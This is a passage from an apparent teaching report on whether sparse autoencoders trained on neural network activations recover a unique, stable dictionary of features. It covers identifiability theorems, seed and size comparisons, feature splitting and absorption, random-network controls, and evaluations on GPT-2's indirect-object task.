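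For this to work, every atom i must appear in two active sets that have only i in common. This condition is stronger than Nelson and colleagues' summary of it, which is that no two atoms always occur together. If the latent for "dog" is active only when the latent for "animal" is, any two active sets that contain "dog" also share "animal", so the condition fails even though "animal" often appears without "dog". It would also fail for every other latent if a single latent were active on every token.

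The condition applies to the SAE's codes, not the network's features, so an SAE could satisfy it even if its "animal" latent doesn't activate on dogs. Two such SAEs might agree almost perfectly while both miss the same general feature on the same inputs.

The weights must vary too. For each active set, the codes have to fill some region of k-dimensional space, which rules out features that are simply on or off. The paper was accepted with a weaker version of this assumption. Its authors found that version was too weak when they later translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Their Lean proof covers the matching of atoms and the resulting bounds, but the step from the corrected assumption to sufficiently varied codes has still been checked only by hand.

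The last requirement is accurate reconstruction, and the explicit bound in the proof is very strict. With k = 40 and activation vectors of length 1, it allows an error of at most about 0.007 on any input, even if the relevant atoms are exactly orthogonal. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore explains what could make SAEs agree but does not guarantee that any of the SAEs trained on real activations will.

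#### The modified SAE

The paper's "identifiable SAE" (iSAE) replaces the TopK step of a TopK SAE with AbsTopK, which keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, so a latent can be negative and one atom can replace two opposite ones. It also adds a penalty for overlap among the 2k atoms that respond most strongly to an input. A variant, iSAE-ME, replaces the one-pass encoder with five LISTA-style steps.

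The penalty's overlap score for two atoms with cosine similarity c is c². For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the score is about 79/768, or 0.10. On Pythia-160M, it was 0.183 for both TopK and AbsTopK, but 0.114 with the penalty, so the penalized competing atoms overlapped little more than random ones would.

All the SAEs had 768-dimensional inputs and 4,096 latents, with 40 active. The table gives the mean squared error and the code overlap, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching latents between the runs. DINOv2 is an image model.

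| SAE | Artificial: error | Artificial: overlap | Pythia-160M: error | Pythia-160M: overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

On artificial data with random atoms, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly stable, although its typical error of about 0.03 is above the theorem's limit. The comparison with TopK is less impressive than it looks because the artificial coefficients can be negative. An SAE with non-negative codes would therefore need two latents for each of the 4,096 features, and it has only one per feature.

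On real activations from Pythia-160M and DINOv2, no variant beats the TopK SAE on both reconstruction error and the overlap between two runs' codes. On Pythia-160M, two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents, and two AbsTopK runs share about 31. Adding the overlap penalty to AbsTopK lowers this to about 28, but raises the overlap on DINOv2. iSAE-ME reconstructs best on both models but has the lowest code overlap. Measured by the distance between matched codes, its runs agree more closely than TopK's on Pythia-160M (0.297 against 0.492), but not on DINOv2.

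Nelson and colleagues also ran orthogonal matching pursuit on each dictionary to separate the dictionary's effect from the encoder's. On Pythia-160M, the penalty raised the code overlap under this solver from 0.398 to 0.472, so it made the dictionaries easier to use consistently. But codes from the SAE's own encoder agreed more between runs than the solver's codes did. Nelson and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining instability comes from optimisation, and that SAEs of this size may also be too small for the data.

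Greater stability did not make the latents clearly more useful either. Sparse probing accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four designs, with TopK slightly ahead.

### A three-step argument for interpretable codes

Klindt and colleagues combine several kinds of theorem in one argument, so it is a good test of whether students can keep the questions separate.

1. A network trained to classify its inputs represents the variables behind the data up to a linear transformation.
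2. If those variables are sparse, sparse coding can recover them from the network's activations.
3. Because the true variables are unknown, interpretability scores can show whether the recovery worked.

The first step relies on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024). They prove that the map from the hidden variables to the activations is linear if a particular process with clustered classes generates the data, training reaches the global minimum of the classification loss, and the activations have as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. The last assumption excludes superposition.

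Because of this restriction, the second step does not follow from the first. If there are as many variables as dimensions, the theorem applies, but the linear map can be inverted, so compressed sensing is unnecessary. This is the square problem that Spielman, Wang and Wright solved. If there are more variables than dimensions, compressed sensing is the right tool, but the theorem no longer shows that the activations are linear in the variables. The two steps also describe different kinds of variables. In the first, the variables form a fixed-length vector whose entries are usually mostly non-zero, while the second needs most of them to be zero.

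Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches and list them as open questions. In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues report that a 2026 version of the argument still has the restriction on dimensions.

The closest thing to a reply is the original paper's definition of superposition, which requires the map from variables to activations to be linear. This makes linearity a premise, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments such as the elephant and the pink ball in the superposition lesson. A proof of linearity for the overcomplete case might still be possible. A linear map to fewer dimensions cannot be one-to-one on all codes, but it can be one-to-one on sparse codes, which the spark condition guarantees. A new theorem would have to derive linearity from that weaker property.

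The second step also has a gap, because compressed sensing assumes a known dictionary. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to dictionary learning, citing Hillar and Sommer for recovery up to order and scale. Their argument therefore requires what that theorem requires, which is exact reconstruction and a vast range of combinations. They also accept that ordinary SAEs fall short of the best possible recovery.

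In the third step, they assume that a true feature is always more interpretable than a linear mixture of true features. A detector for elephants is easier to describe than one for elephants and balls, but if "dog" and "cat" are both true features, their sum could be a clear detector for common pets. What people group together also depends on context. Klindt and colleagues give the example of "apple", which goes with "orange" when the topic is fruit and with "android" when it is operating systems. Bricken and colleagues also found explainable latents in a shuffled network, which is a further reason for caution.

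A teacher can still use the argument by restating its first step as an assumption. Suppose activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, the active sets are varied enough, and the reconstruction is accurate. Students can then identify which theorem would imply that the dictionary is unique, and which of the theorem's conditions they could measure on a real SAE.

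## Comparing the theorems with dictionaries learned in practice

SAEs trained on language models meet few of the conditions in the identifiability theorems, so only experiments can show whether they find one stable dictionary. Researchers have trained SAEs on data with known atoms. They have also compared dictionaries from runs that differ in random seed, number of latents or training data. In these comparisons, frequently active latents tend to reappear, many rarely active ones do not, and agreement between runs falls as SAEs get larger.

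### Artificial data with known features

The strictest test with known atoms is Plascencia's experiment, whose low recovery rate the report's opening mentioned. He drew 256 random unit atoms in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active in one signal out of 32, so a signal contained about eight features, with weights between 1 and 2. In some settings he also nested features, so that a child feature could appear only with its parent. He trained SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty on 262,144 signals, from 20 random starts in each of ten settings.

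A true feature counted as recovered if it had an atom of its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, or within about 18 degrees of the right direction. None of the 200 SAEs recovered all 256 features. In the best setting, which had 512 latents, an average of 3.6% of the features were recovered, or about nine per run. The average over all 200 runs was 0.42%. Plascencia then ran 3,300 more fits with ordinary small batches, covering every setting in the planned grid, and the best average was 4.6%. Doubling the training in one setting raised the median similarity between a feature and its closest atom only from 0.727 to 0.729.

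The theorems assume sparse codes, and the learned codes were not sparse, so these failures don't contradict them. In all ten settings, the average code had at least 75 active latents, more than the signal has dimensions. Plascencia counted any activation above 10⁻⁸ as active, so some of these were negligible. With so many atoms available, an SAE can reconstruct signals well even if the atoms point in the wrong directions. The experiment does show that L1 training can settle far from any solution the theorems describe. Plascencia did not test TopK.

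Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Position* on an easier problem, with 16 atoms in eight dimensions and three active at a time. They set the SAE's width and k to the true values. Their score pairs each learned atom with one true atom and averages the absolute cosine similarities. TopK scored 0.97 and the ReLU SAE 0.63. The ReLU SAE's score is close to chance, since by a rough calculation random atoms would score about 0.6 in so few dimensions.

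The result for TopK depends on how closely the number of latents matches the number of features in the data. When Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs 160 latents for 80 features, the score against the true atoms was still 0.95, but separate runs scored only 0.77 against each other because the spare latents ended up different in each run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the score against the true atoms was 0.75 and the score between runs was 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so we can't tell which case a real SAE resembles.

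### Two SAEs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, changing only the seed for the initial weights. They paired the latents twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents passed, and on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,072 did. Even with nine SAEs to compare, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight.

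Song and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same small model. Their TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents had a mean similarity of 0.80 between paired atoms, compared with about 0.15 for random atoms in 768 dimensions. They argue that suitable design choices can make SAEs highly consistent and that researchers should routinely report consistency.

The figure of 0.80 is a mean similarity, though students often read it as "80% shared". The mean would be 0.80 if 70% of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.33. It would also be 0.80 if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, and then every latent would pass the 0.7 threshold. The table compares the main results. Its last three rows come from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, in which Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg trained SAEs on embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

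| Study | Model | Latents | Compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Atoms, mean similarity | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Atoms, at least 0.7 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Atoms and encoder weights, at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Atoms and encoder weights, at least 0.7 | 30% |
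| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 512 | Atoms, at least 0.7 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 4,096 | Atoms, at least 0.7 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding | 32,768 | Atoms, at least 0.7 | 54.5% |

Size probably explains much of the difference. In the Gemini rows, which share one model and one matching rule, agreement falls steeply as the SAE grows. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with more latents, and their Pythia SAEs were twice as wide as those of Song and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, reports that SAEs usually share fewer than 50% of their latents, which fits the larger SAEs in the table but not the smaller ones.

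The number of matches also depends on the matching rule. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder weights to agree as well as the atoms, which can only lower the count. Gerasimov and colleagues first let several latents share a partner, but found almost the same matches when they required one-to-one pairing. The threshold is lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 45 degrees. By this rule, the wrong dictionary in the identifiability lesson, with its two atoms rotated by 45 degrees, would match the true one completely.

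Architecture cannot explain the contrast between 42% and 0.80, because both figures are for TopK SAEs, though the two studies disagree about which architecture is more stable. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, partly because many latents in their ReLU SAEs were rarely active. For each architecture, they also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement between runs, so their 0.80 is a best case, and the ranking might change with settings chosen for reconstruction. Training length doesn't explain the contrast either. Longer training raised the overlap in Paulo and Belrose's tests, but they got the 42% after training on 8 billion tokens, while Song and colleagues trained on only 500 million.

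### Which latents reappear

Rare latents match their partners much less closely than common ones do, which an average over all latents doesn't show. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the mean similarity between a latent and its partner was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in seed and counted how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents, those that rarely reappeared, were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

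Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction also did much less damage than removing stable ones, to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents, to allow for their lower activity. Someone who studies only frequent latents can therefore worry less about the seed. But a rare latent can matter to a particular investigation, and a good explanation does not show that a latent is stable. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of the US Supreme Court. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but the other SAE had no counterpart.

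A latent can fail to reappear even though both SAEs have found the same region of activation space. Suppose one run learns the three coordinate axes as atoms and another learns

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

These are also perpendicular unit vectors, so both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no atom in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any atom in the other, so the matching rule produces no matches. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern on a larger scale. The unstable atoms of one run occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable atoms' subspace also accounted for most of the unstable atoms in other runs. The data seem to determine the subspace but not the axes within it, the same ambiguity that the matrix M represented in the identifiability lesson. A teacher can use this example to explain why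 unstable atoms aren't necessarily random.

Users need the latent activations to match as well as the atoms. Nelson and colleagues found that two SAEs with similar dictionaries can still activate different latents on the same input.

### Splitting, absorption and the nested example

Changing the number of latents raises a different problem, because a larger SAE may describe the same data in finer detail. Patrick Leask and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether latents are canonical, meaning unique, complete and atomic. They found that the latents vary with dictionary size. They also trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first, and it broke many of those atoms into more specific parts. This is evidence against treating the latents of any one SAE as the basic units of the network, though a larger or better trained SAE might still contain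 such units.

Feature splitting replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones, as when Anthropic's single latent for base64 became three. In feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption*, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words starting with L may fail to fire on "lion" because a more specific latent for that word fires instead.

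Students can work out why on the board. Let p be the atom for a parent feature such as "animal" and c the atom for a child such as "dog", where p and c are perpendicular unit vectors. An animal that isn't a dog gives the input p, and a dog gives p + c. We can set the bias b to zero, which is reasonable if most inputs contain neither feature.

| Dictionary | Code for p | Code for p + c | L1 norm for p + c |
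|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly and have the same loss on p. On p + c, the second dictionary has a lower L1 norm and only one active latent instead of two. Minimizing the objective therefore favors the second dictionary, in which the "animal" latent is inactive whenever the animal is a dog. This results from the objective rather than a training failure, so a better encoder would not help.

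The loss also favors the absorbed dictionary in an SAE with a fixed k if k is too small. With k = 1, the dictionary of p and c leaves a squared error of 1 on the second input, while the absorbed dictionary leaves none. With k = 2, neither dictionary leaves any error, so both have the same loss. Peng and colleagues cite Chanin's finding that a wrong k makes the learned atoms correlated with one another. Chanin suggested using how close the atoms are to perpendicular as a guide when choosing k.

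Plascencia's experiment complicates this account. The research agenda that set the experiment proves that the absorbed dictionary is the best possible one for two nested features with exact sparse coding. Yet none of his SAEs learned a merged atom, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. His definition of a merge was strict and his child features were rare, but the experiment shows that training does not always reach the optimum of its objective.

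### Dorrell's derivation from the objective

The nested example compares only two dictionaries. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty with non-negative codes and unit atoms. The derivation assumes that each input gets its best possible code, so there is no amortisation gap.

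The condition for two latents applies to activations rescaled so that each latent has a mean of 0 and a lowest value, normally "off", of −1. The negative of the atoms' cosine similarity must lie within the range of values that one latent takes while the other is off. If two features are sparse and independent, each varies over its whole range while the other is off, so any angle between their atoms is allowed. But whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, with a rescaled value of −1, so the cosine similarity must be 1, which would make the two atoms identical. A parent latent and a child latent with separate atoms therefore cannot both be part of an optimal dictionary.

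In the nested example, tilting the child's atom c slightly towards the parent's atom p lowers the L1 norm, so the natural dictionary is not even a local optimum. At a tilt of 10 degrees, the dictionary still reconstructs p + c exactly, but the L1 norm drops from 2 to 1.84. At 45 degrees, the norm is 1.41 and the parent's latent switches off.

Splitting and absorption remove the conflict by turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories. After splitting, an SAE has latents for Labradors, poodles and other breeds, but none for dogs in general. After absorption, its "dog" latent represents only dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

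He also asks where splitting ends. If an input activates two atoms, their weights add up to more than the input's length. A new atom pointing straight at the input would need a weight equal only to that length, so adding it lowers the penalty. With enough latents, the best dictionary therefore has one atom for each direction in which the data lie from b, except that inputs close enough to b need none. Splitting eventually stops, but for billions of distinct activation vectors, reaching that point would take far more latents than any SAE in use has.

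Dorrell tested the condition on Joseph Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 active latents, he found no pair that violated it on the kind of text used for training. He did find violations when he applied the SAE to French, German or computer code, so the test can fail. In French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was active, so the two had become parent and child. The lack of violations on training-like text supports the theory only to a limited extent, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and he checked larger groups of latents only by sampling.

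### Fragmented concepts in images

An assumption in the objective can also break up concepts that have no hierarchy. In October 2026 Mencattini and colleagues examined SAEs for image models, which compute one activation vector for each patch of a picture. One object can then be split among several latents, and the map of a single latent can have holes inside the object it should cover. They attribute this partly to the SAE's independence assumption, which the autoencoder lesson introduced. (The assumption concerns patches, not the features within one patch, so this is a different problem from "dog" and "animal".)

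Activations from DINOv2 clearly violate the assumption, since a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. The modified SAE splits the code into a smooth part that neighbours share and a local part for edges and small objects. Its latents matched labelled concepts better and covered more coherent regions under all four sparsity rules tested. The high success rate on artificial data is weaker evidence, because those data were generated from the same smooth and local parts that the new SAE assumes. DINOv2's true features are unknown, so a better match with human labels does not prove that the model uses whole objects as units.

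### A theory in which parent features return

Peng and colleagues assume that each activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most K of M true atoms, with non-negative weights, and that the dictionary preserves the length of sparse codes well enough for every code to be recoverable. They also assume that every set of K atoms occurs in the data, with weights too varied to fit into a few flat subspaces. Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same k, while Peng and colleagues allow both to vary. They prove that no other dictionary meeting the same length condition can reconstruct all the inputs with fewer than K active atoms, and that such a dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K on some inputs.

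A second theorem covers the realistic case, in which the SAE has fewer latents than there are true atoms. It assumes that each atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom, and that the SAE's loss is close to the best possible for its size. An SAE with m latents then recovers a true atom if the atom's frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

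If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i² and the unknown constant is 1, the guarantee covers only about 64 atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents.

A third theorem allows parents and children, so the theory predicts that a large enough SAE with a suitable k has latents for both. It guarantees the pattern of activity but not the child's direction, as one can see from the identity

p + c = (1 + t)p + (c − tp)

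for any positive t. The parent and child latents fire on the same inputs whatever t is, but the child's direction changes.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common latents persist as SAEs grow | Match the atoms of a 4,096-latent SAE with those of every larger one | 72.6% persisted for Gemini, 69.4% for Nemotron |
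| SAEs trained on different data share latents | Compare 16,384-latent SAEs trained on different datasets | 26% to 59% shared; at most 15% for PCA |
| Large SAEs contain parents and children | Find latents for word prefixes, places and species | Average recovery was best at 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

The first result is impressive because a latent had to have a match in all five larger SAEs. Seed variation could account for nearly half of the latents that did not persist, since even a second SAE of the same size matched only 87% of the Gemini atoms. But persistence was lower for wider SAEs. In those with 32,768 latents, 48.5% of the atoms persisted for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron. The overlap across datasets is also well above that of PCA. Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit the weaker claim that SAEs learn strong, frequent patterns whether or not those patterns are the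 network's basic units. The 70% figure is far more than the theorem guarantees in the example above.

The most striking case is a parent feature for words beginning with "a", which appears to split and then return as the SAE grows. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for this prefix was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab". The figure fell to 24% with 2,048 latents and rose to 95% with 131,072. The likely cause of the splitting was a tight limit on the number of active latents, k, rather than the SAE's middling size. Peng and colleagues had raised k from 32 to 128 between the smallest and largest SAEs, and the dip disappeared when they used k = 128 throughout. This agrees with Chanin's point about wrongly set sparsity, but it leaves no clear demonstration of the prediction that a parent feature returns with increasing size alone.

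### Observations that would separate the two theories

Dorrell and Peng and colleagues appear to disagree about whether a large SAE can have a latent for "animal" that fires on dogs. Most of the disagreement comes from their different assumptions.

| | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | L1 penalty | At most k active, with k set correctly |
| Data | Any finite dataset | Sparse sums of true atoms, in rich combinations |
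| As the SAE grows | Latents split until each direction has its own | More true atoms appear, parents included |

The strength of the child feature also matters. If the nested example also includes the input p + 2c, the absorbed dictionary, p and (p + c)/√2, can no longer reconstruct every input with non-negative codes. It leaves a squared error of 0.5 on the new input. The dictionary of p and c has no error, so with k = 2 it now has a lower loss than the absorbed one. With an L1 penalty, however, a dictionary of p and (p + 2c)/√5 does better than p and c. It gives L1 norms of 1.62 for p + c and 2.24 for p + 2c, compared with 2 and 3. Its parent latent now fires on p + c but still misses p + 2c, which also contains the parent feature.

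The clearest test would train L1 and TopK SAEs of increasing width on the same activations, holding the average number of active latents fixed. Dorrell's theory predicts that parent latents in the L1 SAEs will have gaps at every width. If Peng and colleagues are right, parent latents in wide enough TopK SAEs will fire on nearly all their children. Their run with k = 128 is consistent with the second prediction, but they trained no L1 SAEs for comparison.

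The angles between related atoms would also help show whether absorption continues. If it does, the atoms for "ab" and "ap" should both lean towards the atom for "a", and therefore towards each other. In the Gemini SAEs, the median similarity among such prefix atoms fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072, which favours separate atoms. But k also doubled, from 64 to 128, so the experiment would have to be repeated at a fixed k.

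Comparing seeds at larger dictionary sizes could challenge the atomic theory more directly. The theory implies that a moderately common latent that is unstable at one size should become stable at a larger one, but Peng and colleagues compared seeds only up to 32,768 latents. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of latents were shared across seeds in dictionaries of 131,072. That result is discouraging for the theory, though they used a different model and matching rule and did not follow individual latents across sizes.

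For a smaller test with known atoms, a class could repeat Plascencia's experiment using TopK with k = 8, which is close to the true average number of active features. If TopK recovered many more atoms, the L1 penalty would be the likely cause of his poor results. If it did not, the more likely cause would be the encoder or having eight active features in only 64 dimensions. Training 20 of his SAEs with small batches took less than ten minutes.

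## Separating a good description of activations from what the network uses

Even if SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds and sizes had all learned the same dictionary, researchers would have a stable description of the layer's activations but still not know whether the network computes with that dictionary's atoms. Classical dictionaries only have to reconstruct their signals, and nobody claimed that their atoms were used in such a computation.

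### Two networks with the same dictionary

A dictionary can be unique and still not match the network's computation. Suppose every input names either Mary or John, in either first or second place, and a four-dimensional layer has coordinates that stand for Mary, John, first and second. Mary in first place gives the activation vector (1, 0, 1, 0), and John in second place gives (0, 1, 0, 1).

One dictionary has an atom for each coordinate. It rebuilds every input with two latents of weight 1, so the L1 norm is 2. Another has an atom for each combination, such as (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2, and needs only one latent of weight 1.41. As in Dorrell's argument about splitting, an exact code has the lowest possible L1 norm only when the atoms it uses point in the same direction as the input. With four latents and b = 0, the combination dictionary is therefore the only optimum, and all SAEs that reach it will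 have the same atoms.

Two networks can share this layer but differ in the next one. Suppose the first computes x₁ − x₂, which is 1 for Mary and −1 for John in either place, so it uses only the name. The second computes ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1), which is 1 for Mary in first place and 0 for everything else, so it uses one combination of name and place. The best dictionary is the same for both networks because the SAE's training data contain nothing about later layers, so no theorem about activations alone can distinguish them.

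Setting a latent to zero (ablation) does not separate them either. If a student ablates the latent for Mary in first place, both outputs fall from 1 to 0. If they instead replace it with the latent for Mary in second place, the first output stays at 1 and the second falls to 0. An ablation can show that later layers read something along an atom, but to find out what they read, researchers have to change one property while holding the others fixed.

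### Checking sparse coding against the cortex

Image-coding researchers could compare their atoms with real cells, because physiologists had recorded from V1. Olshausen and Field compared a few averages. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998) compared whole distributions in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*. They used ICA, a relative of PCA, to learn filters from a large set of natural images, then compared the filters with simple cells from macaques.

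The distributions of spatial-frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, aspect ratio and length matched well, but those of the spatial frequency that produces the strongest response did not. The filters were close to the finest scale the pixels allow, whereas cells vary much more in scale. The agreement improved when van Hateren and Ruderman later used films instead of still images.

In 2002 Dario Ringach found further mismatches. Both ICA and sparse coding produced receptive fields with more alternating light and dark bands than he saw in macaque cells, and neither produced the broad, weakly oriented fields that are common in monkeys. In 2007 Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer produced the missing shapes by changing the sparsity rule. Earlier models limited average activity, much as an L1 penalty does, whereas theirs limited the number of active units, as a TopK SAE does. Rehn and Sommer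 already knew which shapes were missing, so their success is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

The basic match with V1 was also common to several models. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The 'Independent Components' of natural scenes are edge filters*, used ICA to obtain filters that resembled both simple cells and the results of sparse coding. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng reported in 2011 that even k-means learns edge-like filters from whitened patches. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, noted that oriented filters emerge from many statistical image models, though not from PCA. Edge-like filters in V1 could therefore count as evidence against PCA, but only finer comparisons such as Ringach's could help choose among the other models.

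SAE researchers lack even this check, because a latent is part of the SAE and not of the network it describes. Simple cells exist whether or not anyone runs a sparse coding algorithm, but researchers can't record an independent set of latents from the network to compare with the SAE's.

### Explainable latents from random networks

Without recordings, researchers often judge latents by how well a language model can explain them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores would reveal that a network had learned nothing. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of the same models:

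- one with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, matched to the original's mean and variance;
- one that kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors through which tokens enter the network) but randomised everything else;
- the model as it was before its first training step.

As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never produced the same vector twice.

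A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The trained network had a clearer advantage among the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between trained and random networks.

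The shared equation suggests why this can happen. If an input has the form x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the dictionary but leaves the code just as sparse. Text already has sparse structure when it enters a transformer, and random layers can preserve it. An SAE with a latent for one particular word may then correctly describe a random network's activations, even though the network has learned nothing about that word. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers can also make their inputs look sparser, but they do not know which effect matters more in transformers.

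Trained and random networks did differ clearly in one respect, the range of tokens that activated each latent. In trained networks this range widened in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to explain.

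Earlier results had been more favourable to SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that words and many of the concepts they express are rare, but useful chess concepts need not be. They also note that automated scores did distinguish the trained network from the one with shuffled weights in the study by Bricken and colleagues, though the shuffled network did better on one of that study's automated tests. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title is closer to what they showed, since they do not claim that SAEs miss what trained networks learn.

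A second control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let each atom move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. On Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for explanations and the fully trained one scored 0.90. On a test of causal editing, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

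These soft-frozen atoms are less random than the name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 lets an atom turn 37 degrees from its starting direction, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally at right angles to it. Random atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions start nearly at right angles to almost any given feature, so an atom can learn a good deal within this limit.

The fully frozen decoder is the stricter baseline, and it did worse on most tests. It explained 58% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for the trained SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, against 0.72 to 0.74. But it equalled the trained SAE on one probing test, in which a classifier used only the best latent for each concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents will match a concept by chance when there are tens of thousands of them. Coates and Ng had similarly found that randomly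 chosen patches worked about as well as a learned dictionary for classifying images if the encoder was good. Probing accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training has found the right atoms, though the editing result suggests that learned directions do matter.

### Editing a computation that researchers already understand

Researchers can apply a stricter test where they already know roughly how a network does a task. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with "Mary". Earlier work traced this behaviour to a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. These heads use three properties of the sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and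 which of the two comes first.

Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary using labels. Its atom for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where that is true, minus the average over every sentence. They then judged SAEs against this dictionary on three tests.

1. For sufficiency, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checked whether GPT-2 still preferred the right name.
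2. For necessity, they removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the SAE's error, and checked whether the preference disappeared.
3. For control, they changed one property by removing one latent and adding another. They then checked whether GPT-2 predicted the same token as it did with the activation from a sentence that really had that property.

The third test serves the same purpose for a real network as replacing the latent did for the two toy networks. An SAE with a latent for every combination of the three properties, which would take about 100,000 latents here, could pass the test by overwriting the whole activation, so Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

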